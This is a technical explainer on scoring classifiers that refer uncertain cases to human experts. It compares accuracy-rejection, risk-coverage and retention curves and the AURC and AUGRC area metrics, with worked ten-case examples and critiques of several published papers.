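# Accuracy-rejection and retention curves for scoring uncertainty-based referral

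## Referring cases by uncertainty, and the curves that record it

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as diseased or healthy for an eye scan, or one of four answers for a multiple-choice exam question. An ordinary classifier answers every case, even when its answer is close to a guess. Under uncertainty-based referral, the classifier also gives each case a number that measures how uncertain its answer is. Cases with a high number go to a person, and the rest keep the classifier's answer. Other names for this arrangement include classification with a reject option, selective classification and abstention.

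*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the attraction of referral as more reliable answers from the machine, with people spending time on only a small share of the cases. These two aims conflict. A classifier that answers only the case it is most confident about will nearly always be right, but it is useless. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the number of cases referred to a person. Researchers report a curve instead, with accuracy or error on one axis and the share of cases referred (or kept) on the other.

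### Score, threshold and expert

Each case has a numerical uncertainty score. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen class. Some authors use a confidence score, which is the same thing in reverse, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The curves depend only on how the score orders the cases, so doubling every score doesn't change them.

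Franc and colleagues prove which order of referral is best for several design goals. One goal, which they trace to a 1970 paper by Chow, is to assign a penalty to each referral and minimise the total expected loss. Another is to set a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it. A third is to fix the share of cases that the machine must answer and minimise the errors among them. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the best rule for each goal is to refer the cases whose probability of error, given the input, exceeds a threshold that depends on the goal. The true error probabilities of a real classifier are unknown, so practical scores are estimates of them or substitutes for them. The curves show how well a score places errors ahead of correct predictions, which is called its ranking quality.

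Cases ranked above the uncertainty threshold are referred to the person. On a finished test set, the threshold can be chosen so that exactly 20% of the cases are referred. In use, cases arrive one at a time, so the threshold must be set beforehand, and the share of cases above it depends on what arrives. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that reason together, cautions that its own curves are offline measurements and do not by themselves demonstrate a working policy. Ties are a smaller problem. A single decision tree gives the same probabilities to every case in the same leaf, so a threshold must refer all of them or none. Franc and colleagues use a random draw to decide which cases at the threshold to refer.

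The last part is the expert who answers the referred cases. Some of the curves don't account for how good the expert is. The retention curve does, by assuming that the expert is always right, which real experts are not.

### Coverage, two kinds of risk, and failure AUROC

Take a test set of N cases with known correct answers. Suppose the classifier keeps the k cases with the lowest uncertainty scores and refers the rest. The kept cases form the retained set. Write e(k) for the number of errors in it. The basic quantities are then:

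- coverage: c = k / N
- referral rate: 1 − c = (N − k) / N
- selective risk: e(k) / k
- generalised risk: e(k) / N

Coverage is also called the retention fraction, and the referral rate is also called the rejection rate. Retained accuracy is one minus the selective risk. When no cases are referred, k equals N, the two risks are equal, and retained accuracy is the classifier's base accuracy.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the general form of the first and third of these formulas. They define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is the probability of accepting case x. Coverage is the expected value of g over the distribution of cases. Risk is the expected value of the loss times g, divided by the coverage. The fractions in the list are the special case for a finite test set where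 g is always 0 or 1 and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

Selective risk and generalised risk have the same numerator and different denominators, and much of the confusion about the curves starts here. Selective risk tells a user how often the machine's own answers are wrong. Generalised risk tells whoever runs the whole service how many wrong machine answers slip through per case received. One follows from the other by a multiplication:

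generalised risk = coverage × selective risk

None of these quantities isolates ranking quality, since a classifier with few errors will look good on all of them whatever its score does. The usual measure of ranking quality alone is the failure AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve with errors as the thing to detect. It is the probability that a randomly drawn error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn correct prediction, with ties counting half. To compute it, pair every error with every correct prediction and count:

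failure AUROC = (pairs in which the error is more uncertain + ½ × tied pairs) / (errors × correct predictions)

A score that ranks every error above every correct prediction gets 1, and a score unrelated to correctness gets 0.5 on average. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), an evaluation of uncertainty estimates for brain-tumour diagnosis, reports this quantity under the name "U-AUC".

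Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, use a related measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a rank correlation that counts the same pairs but leaves out ties. They print it as C/(C + D), where C is the number of correctly ordered pairs and D the number of wrongly ordered ones. That fraction cannot be negative, yet they report negative values on some datasets, so their figures must be on the scale of (C − D)/(C + D), which runs from −1 to 1. Chance is 0 on that scale, so the figures are not directly comparable with a failure AUROC.

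### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A case can be uncertain because the world is noisy or because the model has seen too little. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part due to noise in the data: two diseases may produce the same scan, and more training will not separate them. Epistemic uncertainty is the part due to limited knowledge of the right model, and more data can reduce it. Together they make up total uncertainty. A common way to measure them uses an ensemble, a set of classifiers trained separately for the same task, and entropy, a measure H of how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the classes. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, write the decomposition in this form, with the averages running over the members of the ensemble:

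H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty, the first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information is epistemic uncertainty, which grows as the members disagree more. If two members each give two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one member instead gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction and total uncertainty stay the same, but each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits are epistemic.

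This division only roughly matches the reasons for referral that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish. They use "novelty rejection" for cases unlike the training data, and "ambiguity rejection" for cases where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and class. Ambiguity in their sense includes a model of the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true boundary is curved. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, count this as epistemic. An ensemble of straight lines may agree on the wrong boundary, and mutual information will then not reveal the problem. Any of the three quantities can serve as the uncertainty score, and changing the score changes the order of referral and the curve.

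### Where the curves come from

The reject option is older than accuracy-rejection curves. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, trace it to a 1957 paper in which Chow proposed leaving a case unclassified when no class is probable enough. They also cite Chow's 1970 paper for the general relation that the error rate falls steadily as the rejection rate rises. They add that finding the best trade-off between the two rates requires knowing the class probabilities exactly, and that estimates of them in real applications have considerable error.

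Accuracy-rejection curves appeared in two lines of work in 2009. Shaker and Hüllermeier credit them to a paper by Hühn and Hüllermeier on a learner of fuzzy rules. Nadeem and colleagues, working on the classification of tumours by gene activity, used them to test an assumption others had taken for granted, that the best classifier without a reject option is also the best with one. They trained five kinds of classifier and widened the rejection region from no cases to all cases in 500 steps. In one experiment on synthetic data, a support vector machine was more accurate than a random forest when no cases were rejected, at about 87% against 85%, but the forest was more accurate when half were rejected. Other pairs of curves started together and then diverged, or stayed a constant distance apart. The assumption failed, and comparing classifiers at full coverage proved a poor guide to their performance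 under referral.

A year later, El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the terms risk and coverage in a theoretical study. They asked which combinations of the two a learner can guarantee from a given number of training examples, in the special case where the labels are noise-free and the candidates include a perfect classifier. Their diagram plots risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical axis. Risk-coverage curves today usually swap these axes.

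Curves that still count the referred cases were developed in work on ensembles. In 2019, Malinin and colleagues drew a "rejection curve" in which a human's correct answers replace the model's, starting with the most uncertain. They took the method of assessment from a doctoral thesis of the same year. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data, plots its curves against the retention fraction. Its successor, *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022), uses error-retention curves to judge how well models handle brain scans from unfamiliar hospitals and the power consumption of cargo ships. The curves can use any error measure that can be computed case by case, not just whether an answer is right or wrong.

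### How to draw them

The procedure is nearly the same for all three curves. An evaluator runs the classifier on a labelled test set, records each case's uncertainty score and whether the prediction was wrong, and sorts the cases by score. The evaluator plots the first point with no cases referred, then refers the most uncertain remaining case, recomputes the quantity on the vertical axis, and plots the next point. These last three steps repeat until no cases remain.

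The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy, recomputed on the cases that remain, against the referral rate. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Turning the accuracy-rejection curve upside down and reading it from right to left gives the risk-coverage curve. The retention curve plots generalised risk against coverage.

The curves differ in how they treat a referred case, and this difference confuses readers most often. Accuracy-rejection and risk-coverage curves remove the case from the denominator of the error rate, and also from the numerator if the model was wrong. A retention curve keeps the case in the denominator and sets its error to zero, as if the expert had answered correctly. Malinin and colleagues describe this in *Shifts 2.0* as replacing the model's predictions with the true labels in order of decreasing uncertainty. Both procedures start from the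 same base error at full coverage, which makes the curves look more alike than they are.

The curves also differ once every case has gone to the expert. The retained set is then empty, so its accuracy is zero divided by zero. Nadeem and colleagues set it to 100%, so that all their curves end at the same point. *CUSP* stops the curve when one case is left. The retention curve needs no such convention, because zero errors out of N cases is an error rate of zero.

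### Ten cases worked through

Suppose a classifier answers ten cases, ranked from most confident (rank 1) to least confident (rank 10). It gets only the cases at ranks 3 and 9 wrong. Referral starts at rank 10 and moves towards rank 1.

| Cases referred | Coverage | Errors in retained set | Retained accuracy | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
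| 1 | 0.9 | 2 of 9 | 78% | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 of 8 | 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 of 7 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 of 6 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1 of 3 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 of 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 of 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | none left | undefined | undefined | 0 |

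At referral rates of 0, 20, 50, 70 and 80%, the accuracy-rejection curve has values of 80, 87.5, 80, 67 and 100%. The retention curve has values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 at the same rates.

Both curves describe the same referrals. The first referral removes a correct prediction, so it eliminates no error. The second removes the error at rank 9. The next five remove only correct predictions, leaving the error at rank 3 among the classifier's most confident answers. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, raising the referral rate from 20% to 70% gives the expert 500 more cases to read but leaves the same 100 wrong machine answers. The retention curve is flat over this range, while the accuracy-rejection curve falls because those 100 errors are now among 300 machine answers instead of 800.

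The example has two errors and eight correct predictions, which form 16 pairs of one error and one correct prediction. The error at rank 9 is more uncertain than the seven correct predictions at ranks 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the error at rank 3 is more uncertain than the two at ranks 1 and 2. The failure AUROC is therefore 9/16, or about 0.56, barely better than chance. If the cases at ranks 9 and 10 had equal scores, their pair would count half and the value would rise to 9.5/16. Gamma leaves out tied pairs, so it would use 9 correctly ordered pairs out of 15.

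A reader with a required accuracy or a limit on referrals can use the curve to choose an operating point. Nadeem and colleagues describe both uses: the reader can find the lowest rejection rate that reaches a desired accuracy, or read off the accuracy at an acceptable rejection rate. For the ten cases, reaching 85% accuracy requires referring 20%. If the goal is retained accuracy, an expert with time for half the cases should also take only 20%, because further referrals lower it. That would be odd advice for a service in which the expert is free and always right, and the retention curve does not support it, because on that curve the extra referrals neither help nor hurt.

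### Why retained accuracy can fall

Suppose the retained set holds k cases with e errors, and the next step refers m of them, b of which are errors. Selective risk goes from e/k to (e − b)/(k − m), and it drops exactly when b/m is larger than e/k. Retained accuracy therefore improves only if the referred cases have a higher error rate than the set they leave, and it falls if they have a lower one. Generalised risk goes from e/N to (e − b)/N. Since b cannot be negative, generalised risk can only fall or stay level, however bad the score is.

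The same condition explains the steady fall in error that Chow described. If cases are referred in order of their true error probabilities, each referred case is at least as likely to be wrong as the average case that remains, so the expected selective risk never rises. Shaker and Hüllermeier accordingly expect a learner that quantifies its uncertainty well to have a steadily rising accuracy-rejection curve. This holds on average, but on a single test set even a perfect score will produce small dips. A case with a 40% chance of being wrong is more likely to be right, and referring a correct case slightly lowers the accuracy on the rest. Shaker and Hüllermeier averaged over 100 random splits of their data, which smooths out such dips.

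Dips at high referral rates are the least reliable. When three cases are left, a single error lowers accuracy by 33 percentage points, as the ten-case example shows, while at full coverage on a test set of thousands it would have no visible effect. By contrast, a long decline at moderate referral rates usually means that the model made some errors with high confidence.

Measures other than accuracy can also dip. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) includes referral curves for models that look for diabetic eye disease, with the area under the ROC curve for the diagnosis itself on the vertical axis. Some of these curves fall towards the right-hand side, then recover over the last few examples, where nearly all the remaining predictions are correct.

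### Random and oracle referral

A curve is hard to judge on its own, so authors usually draw two others beside it, one for random referral and one for oracle referral. Random referral hands over cases in an order unrelated to correctness. Oracle referral uses hindsight to hand over every error before any correct prediction. (Malinin and colleagues also use "oracle" for the human who supplies the correct answers.) If r is the base error, meaning the error rate with nothing referred, and c is coverage, the shapes are as follows.

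| Curve | Random referral, on average | Oracle referral |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-rejection | 1 − r | min(1, (1 − r)/c) |
| Risk-coverage | r | max(0, 1 − (1 − r)/c) |
| Retention | rc | max(0, c − (1 − r)) |

The random entries hold because a random part of the test set has, on average, the same error rate as the whole. Retained accuracy therefore stays at its starting value. Generalised risk is coverage times that constant error rate, so it falls in a straight line from r at full coverage to zero when every case is referred to the expert. The curves for any single random order will vary around these lines.

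If a fraction r of the cases are errors, the oracle refers all of them first. Each of these referrals removes one error, so generalised risk falls by exactly as much as coverage does until it reaches zero at a referral rate of r, and it stays there. Retained accuracy rises over the same range, along a slightly steepening curve, and then stays at 100%. In the ten-case example, where r = 0.2, an oracle would need two referrals to clear all errors, while referral by the classifier's actual score took eight.

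The ten-case classifier does better than random referral at some coverages and worse at others. At coverage 0.8 its generalised risk is 0.1, while random referral would average 0.16. At 0.5 both are at 0.1, and at 0.3 the classifier is still at 0.1 while random referral averages 0.06. A score can also rank correct predictions as more uncertain than errors, which puts its curve on the wrong side of the random line. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* is therefore incorrect in describing random estimates as the worst possible.

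The accuracy-rejection curve leads to the same conclusions, since it is above the random 80% at coverage 0.8, level with it at 0.5, and below it at 0.3. At a fixed coverage the two risks differ only by the factor c, so any comparison comes out the same with either curve. The results can differ only when one reduces a whole curve to a single number, such as the area under it, because the two forms then weight coverages differently.

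### Telling the curves apart in print

A curve's name does not reliably show whether it includes the referred cases. The accuracy-rejection curve excludes them, while the rejection curve of Malinin and colleagues and the error-retention curve of *Shifts 2.0* include them. But *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of abstention in models that answer questions about music, uses "error retention curve" for the error rate among only the most confident answers, which is selective risk. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), on models that take both images and text, likewise computes its "accuracy–retention curve" on the retained subset alone.

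The random baseline, if drawn, shows which kind of curve a paper has plotted. If the baseline is horizontal, as in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, the plot is a risk-coverage curve, which leaves referred cases out of the error rate. If it slopes to zero error as coverage goes to zero, the plot is a retention curve, which still counts those cases but with a perfect expert's answers. Without a baseline, an error curve that rises anywhere as more cases are referred cannot be a retention curve. The distinction matters because an error of 0.1 at 50% coverage means that one in ten of the classifier's own answers is wrong on a risk-coverage curve, but one in five on a retention curve.

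## Areas under the curves and how they weigh each error

Researchers usually report the area under the curve because whole curves are hard to compare. The curves of two models often cross, in which case neither model is better at every referral rate. A benchmark may test a dozen uncertainty scores on several data sets, which gives too many curves to judge by eye. Statistical tests and training procedures also need a single number for each model.

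Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) introduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* because the field had no agreed way to measure the quality of a confidence score. Some groups reported an area under the ROC curve. Others used measures that also depend on whether the stated probabilities are accurate, while Geifman and his co-authors cared only about how the score orders the cases. Their example network, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes, misclassified about 29% of 10,000 test images with none referred, and about 6% of the remaining images with the less confident half referred. AURC averages such error rates over all coverages.

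### The area as an average

With e(k) again the number of errors among the k most confident of N cases, the two main areas are:

- AURC = (1/N) × the sum of e(k)/k for k from 1 to N
- AUGRC = (1/N) × the sum of e(k)/N for k from 1 to N

AURC averages the selective risk. AUGRC averages the generalised risk, so it is the area under a retention curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed AUGRC as a replacement for AURC. Some papers report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, AUARC, for which higher is better. Accuracy is one minus the selective risk, so AUARC = 1 − AURC, and any objection to AURC also applies to AUARC.

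Franc and colleagues explain AURC as an expected value. If coverage, the share of cases the machine keeps, has not yet been chosen and every value is equally likely, AURC estimates the expected error rate among the machine's answers. Under the same assumption, AUGRC is the expected share of all cases that the machine keeps and gets wrong. Traub and colleagues call these errors silent failures because no expert sees them.

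In the earlier ten-case example, with errors at ranks 3 and 9, the selective risks add up to 1.64 and the generalised risks to 1.0. Dividing each sum by ten gives an AURC of 0.164 and an AUGRC of 0.100.

### The weight of a single error

Both areas are sums over errors, and each error's share depends only on its rank. Take an error at rank t. Retained sets of fewer than t cases leave it out, and all larger ones include it. In a retained set of k cases, it adds 1/k to the selective risk and 1/N to the generalised risk. Adding these amounts for every k from t to N and dividing by N gives the weights:

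- in AURC: (1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N), which is close to −ln(t/N)/N unless t is very small
- in AUGRC: (N − t + 1)/N²

In their appendix, Traub and colleagues give the second numerator as N − t − 1. This must be a slip, since it would give an error at the last rank a negative weight. The numerator should be N − t + 1, because that many retained sets contain the error and, by their derivation, it adds 1/N to the risk in each.

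For ten cases the weights are as follows.

| Rank of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The weights at ranks 3 and 9 add up to the AURC of 0.164 and the AUGRC of 0.100 found above. If the error at rank 3 moves to rank 1, so that the classifier's most confident answer is wrong, AURC nearly doubles to 0.314, while AUGRC rises only to 0.120.

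Moving an error up from rank t + 1 to rank t adds 1/(Nt) to AURC and 1/N² to AUGRC. The effect on AURC is therefore much larger near the top of the ranking than near the bottom, while the effect on AUGRC is the same at every rank. With ten cases, moving an error from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.1 to AURC, and moving one from rank 10 to rank 9 adds 0.011.

The contrast grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 cases, one error at rank 100 adds as much to AURC as 90 errors at rank 9,500, and as much to AUGRC as 20. Both areas rightly give confident errors more weight, because those errors are accepted at more thresholds. If errors were spread evenly over the ranking of a large test set, those in the most confident tenth would account for 33% of AURC and 19% of AUGRC.

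### Five requirements for a metric

Traub and colleagues argue that these weights make AURC unfit for comparing methods. They set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. It should respond both to the classifier's performance and to the ranking quality of its confidence score.
2. If one of these two improves and the other stays the same, the metric should improve.
3. It should measure ranking quality by how far the order is from the best one, as the failure AUROC does by counting wrongly ordered pairs.
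4. It should work with any confidence score, including one that does not come from the classifier's own output.
5. It should work with other measures of error than right or wrong, such as those for unbalanced classes or for outlining a tumour in an image.

Failure AUROC does not meet the first requirement, because it ignores how many errors the classifier makes. Measures of probability accuracy, such as the Brier score, do not meet the fourth. In their analysis, AURC fails the second and third, and AUGRC meets all five. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC, and it improves whenever either does.

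Four versions of the ten-case example show what goes wrong with AURC.

| Errors at ranks | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.164 | 0.100 |
| 5 and 7 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| 1 and 9 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.314 | 0.120 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.38 | 0.292 | 0.190 |

A classifier with errors at ranks 5 and 7 has the same accuracy and failure AUROC as one with errors at ranks 3 and 9, but its AURC is lower. More troubling, a classifier with errors at ranks 3, 5 and 6 has a lower AURC than one with errors at ranks 1 and 9, even though it makes more errors and ranks them worse. Traub and colleagues show the same two effects with three invented rankings of 20 predictions.

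The strength of this objection depends on the third requirement. AURC improves whenever a single error becomes a correct answer and the order stays the same, and whenever an error trades places with the correct prediction just below it. It breaks the second requirement only because failure AUROC counts all wrongly ordered pairs equally, while AURC does not. Someone who thinks confident errors should count more, so that an error at rank 1 is much worse than an error at rank 3, could reject failure AUROC as the measure of ranking quality and would then see no inconsistency.

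### Thirteen scores on six data sets

Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice matters in practice by comparing 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, including house numbers, wildlife photographs and lymph node tissue. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, which are random samples of the same size drawn with replacement. They ranked the scores by AURC and by AUGRC in each sample, then averaged the ranks. The three best scores differed between the two metrics on five of the six data sets. Significance tests across the bootstrap samples indicated that each metric's ranking was stable, so chance variation in the test data is unlikely to explain the differences.

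The changes in rank were mostly below first place. On the original test sets, without resampling, the same score or scores ranked first under both metrics on all six data sets, and the top three changed on only three. For some methods, the main comparison used training settings chosen separately for each metric, so a change in rank could partly come from a different trained model. Many of the differences remained when the ranking was repeated with shared settings.

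One remaining difference was in how two scores ranked on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. DG-Res is a "reservation" score that a network learns during training. MCD-PE is the entropy of the average prediction when the same network runs many times with random units switched off. DG-Res came eighth and MCD-PE fifth by AURC, but DG-Res came third and MCD-PE seventh by AUGRC.

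In their worked example, the system with DG-Res had higher accuracy and ranked errors better, but the system with MCD-PE had the lower AURC because DG-Res made a few confident errors. The four most confident of its 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, at coverages up to about 0.27. The authors found highly ambiguous or mislabeled images among the most confident errors of both systems.

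A wrong label makes a confident, correct answer count as a confident error, which raises AURC more than any other kind of error. A few labelling mistakes can therefore determine which of two good classifiers scores better, since most of their real errors are far down the confidence ranking. Inspecting the few most confident errors by hand takes minutes and can guard against this. The inspection is useful for any of the areas, but it does not show how much a genuine confident error should count.

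### Which coverages should count

There is a good argument for selective risk itself, since it is what matters to a patient whose scan the machine has read. Traub and colleagues accept this and recommend selective risk for judging a system at one chosen threshold. They object only to averaging it over all thresholds.

Counting patients makes their objection clearer. AURC gives equal weight to the error rates at 1% coverage, where the machine answers for one patient in a hundred, and at full coverage, where it answers for everyone. Counting each machine answer equally instead means multiplying the selective risk at each coverage by that coverage, which gives the generalised risk. On a large test set, twice the AUGRC is the share of wrong answers among the machine's answers pooled from all coverages. The concern for the person who receives an answer therefore supports AUGRC at least as well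 as AURC when the comparison covers many thresholds.

In the ten-case example, the classifier with errors at ranks 1 and 9 has a lower selective risk than the one with errors at ranks 3, 5 and 6 whenever the machine keeps five or more cases. The two are level at three and four cases. The first classifier does worse only when the machine keeps one or two cases, which hardly any service would choose to do, but those two coverages are enough to give it the higher AURC.

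A second argument for AURC is that confident errors deserve extra weight, because no practical threshold will catch them and people may rely more on high-confidence answers. Both points are reasonable, but AUGRC already gives an error more weight for each additional threshold at which it is accepted. AURC adds further weight by dividing by the size of the retained set, which is small at high confidence thresholds. That further weight is not derived from the harm confident errors do, so if this harm is known for an application, it would be better to specify it directly.

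The extra weight on confident errors is easier to defend when the aim is to let the machine clear cases without error. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, studied such a task with 917 images of cervical cells. They compared an ensemble of two networks with the better of its two members, using AURC as their main outcome. The ensemble's AURC was 0.0022, against 0.0045 for the single network, with no significant difference in accuracy. The ensemble could also keep 72.8% of its predictions before the first error, compared with 18.3% for the single network. For a laboratory that wants to clear normal slides automatically, this is a large improvement, and it depends entirely on the most confident errors.

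The same study shows how few errors can produce such a figure. By the formula for the weights, an error 18.3% of the way down a ranking of 917 cases adds about 0.0019 to AURC, and the gap between the two systems is only 0.0023. The ensemble had the lower AURC in all five parts of the data that were tested separately, so its advantage probably does not depend on one image. But it also missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single network missed 10. AURC makes no distinction between kinds of error, so it does not reflect the greater danger of a missed abnormality. AUGRC would have the same limitation if it used the same definition of an error.

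When the likely range of coverage is known, a simpler remedy is to average over only that range. If the machine will always keep at least half of the cases, every permitted retained set includes the entire more confident half, so all errors in that half have the same weight and the very large weights at the top disappear. Averaged over five to ten retained cases, the selective risk is 0.18 for the classifier with errors at ranks 1 and 9, and 0.39 for the one with errors at ranks 3, 5 and 6. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for the same purpose.

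AURC is still used despite criticism. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) describe the objections of Traub's group but still treat AURC as the leading measure and as worth training networks on directly. *CUSP* (2026) reports AUARC alongside failure AUROC.

### Estimating AURC from a sample

A test set is a sample, and the AURC computed from it is an estimate of the value for the whole population of cases. Zhou and colleagues worked out what that population value is. Let G(x) be the fraction of the population whose confidence is no higher than that of case x. Then 1 − G(x) is the fraction with higher confidence, and the machine keeps x at every coverage c from 1 − G(x) up to 1. At each of these coverages, the selective risk divides the loss on x by c. Integrating 1/c over this range gives the weight of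 the case:

α(x) = −ln(1 − G(x))

The population AURC is the average of the loss on each case x multiplied by a weight α(x). A case in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and a case with only 1% of the population above it has a weight of 4.6. The weight has no upper limit, but it averages 1 over all cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe AURC as a redistribution of the ordinary error rate that gives more weight to confident cases.

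On a sample of n cases, G(x) is unknown and only the ranks are available. The authors study two estimates of the weight for a case at rank t from the top:

- 1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n
- −ln(t/(n + 1))

The sum of fractions gives the usual AURC, with the weights derived earlier. The logarithm always gives a lower value. For the ten cases with errors at ranks 3 and 9, it gives 0.150 instead of 0.164, and with errors at ranks 1 and 9, it gives 0.260 instead of 0.314.

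Both estimates of the weight are biased downward for the most confident cases and upward for the least confident. For example, the largest possible weight in the usual AURC is 2.7 in a sample of eight, but a case in the top 1% of the population should have a weight of at least 4.6. The largest weights are also the least certain. According to the authors' approximation, the mean squared error of a weight with n = 1,000 is about 0.001 in the middle of the ranking and about 0.5 for a case with 0.1% of the population above it.

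The authors prove that the error of the whole estimate shrinks at a rate of √(ln(n)/n), where n is the number of cases in the sample (their abstract prints n outside the root, which would be much faster). Raising the sample from 1,000 to 4,000 cases cuts the bound by about 45%. In tests on photographs and product reviews, they split each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared the estimates with the value for the full set. Both estimates came closer to the full-set value as the batches grew.

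This uncertainty is serious for a strong classifier on a small test set. Albzour and Lam computed AURC separately on five parts of their data, each with about 183 images. If the most confident answer in one of these parts had been wrong, that part's AURC would have risen by about 0.03, more than ten times the ensemble's reported score.

### An older formula for AUGRC

Franc and colleagues proposed the same quantity as AUGRC before it had that name. They wanted to train an uncertainty score to minimise AURC but considered its sorting step an obstacle, so they proposed the SELE loss as a substitute. For each error, this loss counts the cases that are at least as uncertain, then sums the counts and divides by N². If there are no ties, the count for an error at rank t is N − t + 1, so the SELE loss equals AUGRC.

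They described the SELE loss as a close approximation of AURC and claimed that AURC always lies between the SELE loss and twice the SELE loss. The lower bound holds, but the upper bound does not. With ten cases and errors at confidence ranks 1 and 9, AURC is 0.314 and twice the SELE loss is 0.240. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller counterexample, with five cases and one error in the most confident position. The ratio of AURC to the SELE loss can grow without limit as the test set grows, and it is almost ten with 10,000 cases and a single error in the most confident position.

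However, the two areas gave similar results as training goals. Zhou and colleagues also showed that the sorting step is not a real obstacle, and they trained networks further on each area. For one network on CIFAR-10, training on either area lowered AURC by about 10% compared with further training on the standard loss. For another, the SELE loss lowered it by 11.5% and the direct estimate of AURC lowered it by 10.8%. On CIFAR-100, the direct estimate usually did slightly better.

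### Conventions for computing the area

Papers differ in how they compute "AURC". Franc and colleagues take the plain average of the N selective risks. Geifman and colleagues give a formula in which the machine keeps only cases with confidence strictly above each threshold. Read literally, this formula leaves out full coverage and includes an empty retained set. This is probably a slip, because their formula for oracle referral includes full coverage.

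Albzour and Lam measure the area with the trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines. Their coverage range starts at 1/n, so they divide the area by the width of that range to get an average. *CUSP* applies the trapezoid rule to the accuracy-rejection curve without this division, so a perfect model scores 0.99 on 100 cases instead of 1. The classifier with errors at ranks 3 and 9 scores 0.746, although one minus its AURC is 0.836.

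The table shows the AURC of three ten-case classifiers under four conventions.

| Convention | Errors at 3 and 9 | Errors at 1 and 9 | Errors at 3, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all N selective risks | 0.164 | 0.314 | 0.292 |
| Strict threshold, empty set counted as zero | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.262 |
| Trapezoid rule from 1/N to 1 | 0.154 | 0.254 | 0.277 |
| Trapezoid rule, divided by the width | 0.171 | 0.282 | 0.308 |

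Choosing between the plain average and the trapezoid rule can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. The classifier with errors at ranks 3, 5 and 6 is better than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 9 by the plain average, but worse by the trapezoid rule. This is because the trapezoid rule gives half weight to the first point on the curve, where the error at rank 1 makes the selective risk 100%. The plain average and the undivided trapezoid rule differ by at most 1/N, which is 0.0001 on a test set of 10,000. That gap is negligible for a weak classifier, but less so for one whose AURC is a few thousandths.

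AUGRC also depends on the convention, but more simply. For errors at ranks 3 and 9, the plain average gives 0.100, and the trapezoid rule from zero coverage gives 0.090. The difference is the base error divided by 2N, which is the same however the predictions are ordered, so the convention cannot change which uncertainty score ranks them best.

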